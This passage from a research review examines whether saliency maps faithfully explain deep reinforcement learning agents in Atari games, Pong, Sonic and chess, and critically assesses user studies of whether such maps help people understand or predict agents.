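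For example, if a neuron with a relevance of 10 receives contributions of 3 and 1 from two neurons below, those neurons get relevances of 7.5 and 2.5. The method doesn't blur or hide any part of the frame, so the objection about unnatural frames doesn't apply.

The researchers first calculate the relevance of the 512 neurons in the last hidden layer and keep those that account for 90% of the total. They then trace each one back to the pixels. In the A2C and PPO agents, the actor and critic share this layer, so the profile describes features available to both. The paper introduces the network's output as the agent's policy and doesn't report separate profiles for the critic, so these profiles are not value maps.

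In Breakout, the researchers compared ten agents for each of four algorithms. A2C and PPO are actor-critic methods, while DQN and QR-DQN learn Q-values or, for QR-DQN, the whole distribution of possible returns. By the end of training, the profiles had diverged. The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in reward, $(r_{\text{changed}} - r_{\text{original}})/r_{\text{original}}$:

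| | DQN and QR-DQN | A2C and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attention on the bricks | About 60% | About 20% |
| Change in reward, bricks recoloured | Close to −1 | About 0 |
| Change in reward, score display and wall recoloured | About 0 | About 0 |

A value of −1 means that the agent lost all its reward. Recolouring the score display changed about as many pixels as recolouring the wall above the bricks, so the number of changed pixels can't explain the difference. The Amidar experiment had no such comparison with a less salient region.

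However, the four algorithms fall into just two groups and differ in many other ways, so something unrelated to attention could have made both Q-learning methods fragile. A further experiment addressed this by varying the size of the replay buffer, a store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN reuse during training. The share of attention on the bricks was about 25% with small buffers and about 60% with large ones. DQN agents with smaller buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks. This is stronger evidence because the algorithm stays the same, but there were only three agents for each buffer size and the effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

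The type of output may also play a part. The remaining bricks are a good indicator of how much reward is left, so a network that predicts reward has reason to depend on them, while an actor mainly needs information about the ball and paddle. But output type can't be the whole explanation, because a DQN with a small buffer also predicts reward, and its share of about 25% was close to that of the actor-critic agents.

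A DQN chooses actions using its Q-values, so it plays badly if recoloured bricks distort them. An A2C agent chooses actions with its actor. Its critic might depend on the bricks just as much, and recolouring them could distort its value estimates without lowering the agent's score. The robustness of A2C and PPO is therefore evidence only about their actors, whereas value maps for these agents explain the critic.

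### Two balls in Pong

Another experiment used a custom version of Pong with two balls. In one variant, only the first ball affected the reward. In the other, the agent also gained a point each time it returned the second ball and lost one each time it missed. A2C agents in the first variant gave more attention to the first ball, and those in the other gave more to the second.

The researchers then tested 20 agents from each variant in 100 trials where the paddle could reach only one of the balls. The agents most often went for the ball that had received more attention. Agents trained with the balls' colours swapped developed the same preferences, so the colours weren't responsible.

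Much of this agreement is unsurprising, because the reward rules shaped both the profiles and the choices. Anyone who knew the rules could have predicted the preferred ball without a saliency map. It is more useful to know that agents in the first variant still gave some attention to the worthless ball and sometimes played it, which no one could have predicted from the rules alone.

The percentages come from adding up saliency over each object's pixels, which favours large objects. When the researchers doubled the size of the ball, its share of attention was substantially higher even before training. The 60% for the bricks therefore doesn't mean that bricks determine 60% of an agent's decisions. Comparing agents on the same frames is safer, because the objects are the same size for all of them.

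### The same profiles with blurs

The researchers repeated the main measurements with two gradient methods and with their version of blur saliency, which combines changes in all the activations of the last hidden layer. In the blur profiles, with five agents per algorithm, DQN and QR-DQN also gave the bricks much more weight than A2C and PPO did. In Pong, the preferred ball was the same as before, but the difference between the balls was smaller.

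The blur maps were less precise. In Pong, more than 60% of their saliency fell on the background instead of on any labelled object. They also gave the agent's score much more weight than relevance propagation did. The researchers suggest that the maps' poor sharpness causes this. When the paddle is near the top wall, where the score is, some of its saliency may spill onto the digits.

That is plausible, since the blur used by Greydanus and colleagues still has some effect ten pixels from its centre. But the network may have responded to the digits themselves. Changing the number while the paddle is far from the top of the screen would distinguish between the two explanations.

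The replication supports blurring as a method for finding which objects affect a network's features. It provides less evidence about value maps, because the score counts every neuron equally. If blurring an object changes many neurons that have almost no weight in the critic's final layer, the object will be bright on this map and dark on a value map.

### Why the results differ

The studies by Atrey and colleagues and *Attention Trajectories* differ in almost every part of their design:

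| | Atrey and colleagues | *Attention Trajectories* |
|---|---|---|
| Main prediction | Saliency follows a concept, such as a tunnel, when the game changes | Performance drops when a highly salient object changes |
| Agents in the Atari tests | A2C only | Ten for each of four algorithms |
| Saliency | Moment by moment or in single frames | Averaged over 50 frames |
| Main methods | Blur, object and gradient maps | Relevance propagation |
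| Comparison with a less salient region | No | Yes |

Whether a saliency map predicts the agent's behaviour probably depends most on which behaviour is being predicted. Under Atrey and colleagues' classification, recolouring the bricks and blurring them are both distortions, because they change the pixels but not the state of the game. A map that measures sensitivity to one change in the bricks' appearance has a good chance of predicting sensitivity to another. But to aim at tunnels, the agent has to recognise a tunnel anywhere in the wall and act on it, and a bright patch in one position is little evidence that it does either.

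Averaging a profile over 50 frames also smooths out the quirks of any single position, and comparing algorithms only requires the profiles to be right about large differences. The correlations in Amidar, by contrast, depended on small changes in brightness within one agent's games.

Several studies altered the score display, which makes it useful for comparison. In Amidar, the display was bright, and changing the number harmed the agent. In Breakout, recolouring the display along with the wall had no measurable effect on any algorithm. This shows that the agents didn't need the display to be a particular colour, but they might still have used the number, since recoloured digits may still be legible.

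In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Song, Jiang and colleagues found a third case in Sonic the Hedgehog. They trained agents on 47 levels and made saliency maps with the method of Greydanus and colleagues. The maps were bright on the timer and score in the corner of the screen, and on background objects such as clouds, which move as the player advances. They don't distinguish between actor and critic when they describe the maps.

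They first trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard. It still reached the target reward in training, so the scoreboard contained enough information to memorise the levels. They then trained agents with a black rectangle over the scoreboard and tested them on 11 unseen levels. Covering the scoreboard raised the average reward from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, compared with a standard deviation of 40 between training runs. The retrained agents weren't the ones in the maps, so this doesn't directly show what the original agents relied on, but it does show that the map had revealed a real problem.

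In Amidar and Sonic, a bright score display on the saliency map was a good reason to investigate, and follow-up experiments found that the display affected the agent's play. The maps were much less reliable as evidence of how the agent used the display. These tests all measured how well the agent played, so they don't show whether a critic relies on the score. SARFA doesn't show this either, because it leaves out the value of the state, and its maps didn't highlight the score.

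A direct test would change only the displayed number in Toybox, record the change in the value estimate, and then measure the reward the agent collects as it plays on. If the estimate changes but the reward doesn't, the critic relies on the display and the actor doesn't. A faithful value map should then be bright over the number, and a faithful policy map should be dark there. Witty and colleagues have compared value estimates with later rewards in edited Amidar games, but without saliency maps.

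## Studies of whether the maps help people

Experiments with people measure whether a saliency map is useful, and its fidelity to the agent needs separate tests. A map can have either property without the other. Suppose a chess coach circles the right pieces by hand and tells a student that the circles come from an engine. The student will probably solve more puzzles, even though the circles carry no information about the engine.

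User studies are rare in explainable reinforcement learning. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers in the field, only 16 of which included a user study. Existing studies test people on quite different tasks, and a map that helps with one task may not help with another.

### Choosing the better agent

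Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one that had learned to rely on hint pixels and a control agent that had not. The students first watched plain videos and judged which agent had the more robust strategy. They then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again:

| More robust agent | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 35.5% | 58.1% |
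| Hint-reliant | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of students who chose the control agent rose from 11 to 18. Greydanus and colleagues also asked the students what each agent mainly used to make its decisions. Without maps, 67.7% thought the hint-reliant agent used the ball, and with maps, the same percentage named the hint pixels.

This result is encouraging, but no group watched the plain videos twice, so part of the change could come from a second viewing or from students guessing what the researchers wanted. The researchers also reported no significance test. If seven students switched to the control agent and none switched away, the result is unlikely to be chance ($p \approx 0.02$), but if ten switched to it and three switched away, the evidence is much weaker ($p \approx 0.09$). Of the 31 students, 13 still didn't choose the control agent, although the researchers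 had designed the cue to be easy to see.

In a larger study, *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) trained three Q-networks to play Pac-Man with different rewards. One agent earned the ordinary game points, one earned points only for power pills, and one lost extra points when a ghost caught it. The study split 133 online participants into two groups, which watched short video summaries of the agents' play. One group saw randomly chosen scenes, and the other saw varied scenes in which the best action's Q-value was well above the second-best. Half of each group also saw saliency maps of the chosen action's Q-value, made with relevance propagation instead of blurs.

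Participants then compared the agents in pairs and chose which one they would want to play on their behalf, with a bonus for picking the better player:

| Scenes | Correct without maps | Correct with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 65% |
| Selected | 70% | 71% |

Selecting the scenes helped more than adding maps. Adding maps made almost no difference when the scenes were well chosen, and the improvement from adding them to random scenes just missed significance ($p = 0.062$).

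### Predicting the next move

Knowing which objects matter to an agent isn't enough to predict what it will do, because several objects may pull it in different directions. Iyer and colleagues showed 40 participants clips of Pac-Man that stopped just before an important move. Half then saw three screenshots from the end of the clip, and the other half saw object saliency maps of the same frames. The map group predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5%, which is not a significant difference.

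In one of the ten trials, the maps helped people avoid a common wrong guess. Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or keep going down towards some pellets, and it kept going down. In the screenshot group, 75% predicted a left turn, and nearly all of them mentioned the cherry. In the map group, where the pellets stood out, 60% predicted that Pac-Man would keep going down.

The trial is a good illustration but weak evidence. The maps did significantly better than the screenshots in two of the ten trials and significantly worse in one. The lowest of those three $p$-values was 0.007, and a strict correction for ten comparisons would require a value below 0.005.

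The design also had one flaw that put the map group at a disadvantage and another that may have helped it. The maps replaced the screenshots, so the map group couldn't see the walls or tell clearly which object was which. Iyer and colleagues also define object saliency by the Q-value of the action the agent chooses. If they followed that definition at the decision point, the map depended on the move that participants had to predict, which gave them a clue that a value map would not contain.

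Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared two types of explanation, saliency maps and reward decomposition. Their agent played a simple strategy game, choosing one of four areas to attack at each of 14 decision points. It learned a separate Q-value for each of six kinds of reward, such as damage to an enemy fort, and added them up to choose an action. Reward bars showed these partial Q-values for each action. The saliency maps showed how much each partial Q-value changed when the researchers altered an object, for example by removing a tank, turning a friend into an enemy or changing an object's health by 30%.

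The 124 participants had no training in AI. They saw maps, bars, both or neither, and predicted each attack before seeing the explanation for it. Accuracy depended heavily on the situation, and no group improved over time. At three decision points, the people with both explanations did worst and those with neither did best. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, versus 10 for the other three groups combined. But at another point, everyone who saw only the bars was wrong. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these participants needed the maps to see how much the agent's own health mattered.

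Percentages of correct predictions aren't comparable across games. A random guess is right 25% of the time in this game, but less than 1% of the time in a game with 144 possible actions. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) analyses data from both kinds of game.

### Describing the agent's strategy

After the last decision, Anderson and colleagues asked participants to describe how the agent worked, and scored the answers. The group that saw both maps and bars did significantly better than the group that saw neither ($p = 0.005$). When the researchers pooled the groups, seeing bars had a significant benefit ($p = 0.012$), but seeing maps did not ($p = 0.086$). The scoring may have favoured the bars, because one of the four basic points was that the agent maximises its score, which the bars make fairly obvious.

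The result most relevant to value estimates is about whether participants noticed an error in the agent's predictions. During training, the agent sometimes attacked its own side at random, and its Q-values included the expected penalties. It therefore predicted heavy losses from friendly damage even when attacking an enemy, although after training it attacked friends only when it had no other option. Only eight participants noticed the error, and all eight had seen the reward bars. This makes sense because a saliency map shows which objects affect a prediction but not whether the prediction is too high or too low. A person needs to see the predicted value to find the error, and a map could then help locate the cause.

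Huber, Weitz and colleagues asked participants to select the objects most important to each agent's strategy. With selected scenes, the average score was 2.5 without maps and 2.55 with them. With random scenes, it was 1.5 without maps and 0.73 with them. The researchers tested only whether maps improved the score, which gave $p = 0.965$ for random scenes. The same test in the opposite direction would give about 0.035, so the maps may have lowered scores. But this was one of several comparisons, and nobody had predicted a decrease.

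Maps seemed more useful when participants wrote free descriptions. With selected scenes, the average score rose from 1.50 to 2.13 ($p = 0.088$), mainly because more people noticed that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man.

The researchers set the correct answers in both tasks based on what they knew about the agents' rewards and training. If an agent rewarded for power pills actually navigates by the walls, a faithful map will lead people to an answer that counts as wrong. Huber, Weitz and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may not rely on the objects a person would expect. A follow-up, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), replaced the saliency maps with reward decomposition.

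Towers and colleagues asked 100 online participants to identify an agent's goal. They trained four Q-networks on Ms. Pac-Man to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as fast as possible. Each question showed one game frame with an explanation of the agent's decision, and participants chose among the four goals:

| Explanation | Correct |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
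| Summary of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| SARFA map | 22.5% |

Guessing would give 25%, and with 400 answers per method, 22.5% is within the range of chance. But the errors weren't random, since for each of the four goals, the most common answer among people who saw SARFA maps was wrong.

SARFA was a poor fit for this task because an agent's goal determines what future reward it expects, and SARFA leaves out the value of the state. The reward summary is closer to a value estimate because it breaks the prediction down by time, but it worked well only for the agent that tried to lose a life (50.5%). That was the only agent with negative rewards, so the minus sign revealed its goal.

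### Solving the problem oneself

In the chess study by Puri and colleagues, people didn't have to understand the agent at all. Forty players with Elo ratings of 1600 to 2000 solved 15 puzzles, some with a saliency map and some without. The maps came from Stockfish's move scores:

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.5 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.0 s |
| Method of Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 71.0 s |
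| Method of Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.3 s |

Puri and colleagues write that the maps from the last method were "marginally better" than no map, but in their table, players with these maps solved less than half as many puzzles as players with no map and took 25 seconds longer. They also write in the introduction that SARFA improved accuracy by nearly 25% and cut time by 31% compared with existing methods, but these figures don't match the table either.

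The paper gives no margins of error. If each condition had about 150 attempts and the attempts were independent, SARFA's advantage over no map would be about three standard errors, and the harm from the last method about six. Attempts by the same player aren't independent, so both results are less certain than these estimates imply, but the evidence for the harm is still stronger.

For the maps by the method of Greydanus and colleagues, Puri and colleagues removed one piece at a time instead of blurring. The paper doesn't specify whether these maps used the value score or the policy score. The last method measures the drop in the score of the engine's chosen move. For an engine that always plays its best move, that score is also the value of the position, so these maps are the closest to value maps in any of the studies. They did worst, probably because they highlight pieces that play no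 part in the tactic, like the queen on d1 in the earlier example. This is evidence that such maps are bad hints for finding a move, but not evidence about whether they help people understand an evaluation.

A map's usefulness as a hint also depends on whether the move it explains is good. The engine was very likely right in these puzzles, but a map that explained a blunder would have pointed players towards the blunder. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, found a similar pattern in a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps for image classifiers. The maps usually helped people classify images themselves only when the AI was right, and usually helped them assess the AI only when it was wrong. The chess and Breakout studies fit this pattern, since Stockfish was probably right and the hint-reliant agent was flawed.

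### Why a misleading map can persuade

In another task, Iyer and colleagues found that participants were poor at telling whether object maps matched a clip of Pac-Man. Participants saw a five-second clip and three maps, and were asked whether the maps came from that clip. In half of the trials they did, and in the rest they came from a clip in which Pac-Man was in the same area but moved differently. Participants were right 61.0% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and improved from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second.

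People who can't detect a mismatch can still make up an explanation that fits the map. In a study by Towers and colleagues, participants were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about SARFA maps, but only 24% of those answers were correct.

The usual description of a map encourages such stories. Anderson and colleagues told participants that saliency maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". The comparison is easy to understand, but their maps showed how Q-values changed when an object changed, which is different from gaze. In pilot studies by Huber, Weitz and colleagues, some people thought an agent was good because its highlights were spread over many areas. They took this to mean that it considered more information, but the agent hadn't yet learned what was important. A broad value map could easily mislead people in the same way.

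Asking people whether they find a map convincing doesn't show whether it is faithful. In a study with examples from Super Mario Bros, Enduro and Seaquest, Zuo and colleagues asked participants whether each map's explanation was reasonable and matched their own understanding. As with comparisons to human gaze, this test may reject a faithful map and favor a false one that highlights the nearest enemy. Müller reports that maps for image classifiers often increased people's trust without improving their performance, and that some studies found people accepting wrong predictions uncritically. Automated fidelity scores also tended to disagree with the results of user studies.

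### What a study of value maps would need

None of these experiments clearly tested a map of a critic's $V(s)$. Only Zuo and colleagues and the Breakout study by Greydanus and colleagues used agents with a critic. Zuo and colleagues drew maps for the agents' actions. Greydanus and colleagues don't specify which output they mapped for the students, and their agents had learned to copy an expert's actions, so the value output may have been meaningless.

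A direct test would start with a critic that has a known fault, such as overestimating the value whenever the score ends in a particular digit. Participants would predict which new frames the critic will overvalue. One group would see only the frames and value estimates, another would also see value maps, and a third would instead see equally tidy maps made from a different critic. The third group is important because highlighting anything may change how carefully people look. If the wrong maps helped as much as the right ones, the benefit wouldn't depend on how faithfully the maps represent the critic. None of the studies that measured people's performance included a group that saw maps from a different critic.
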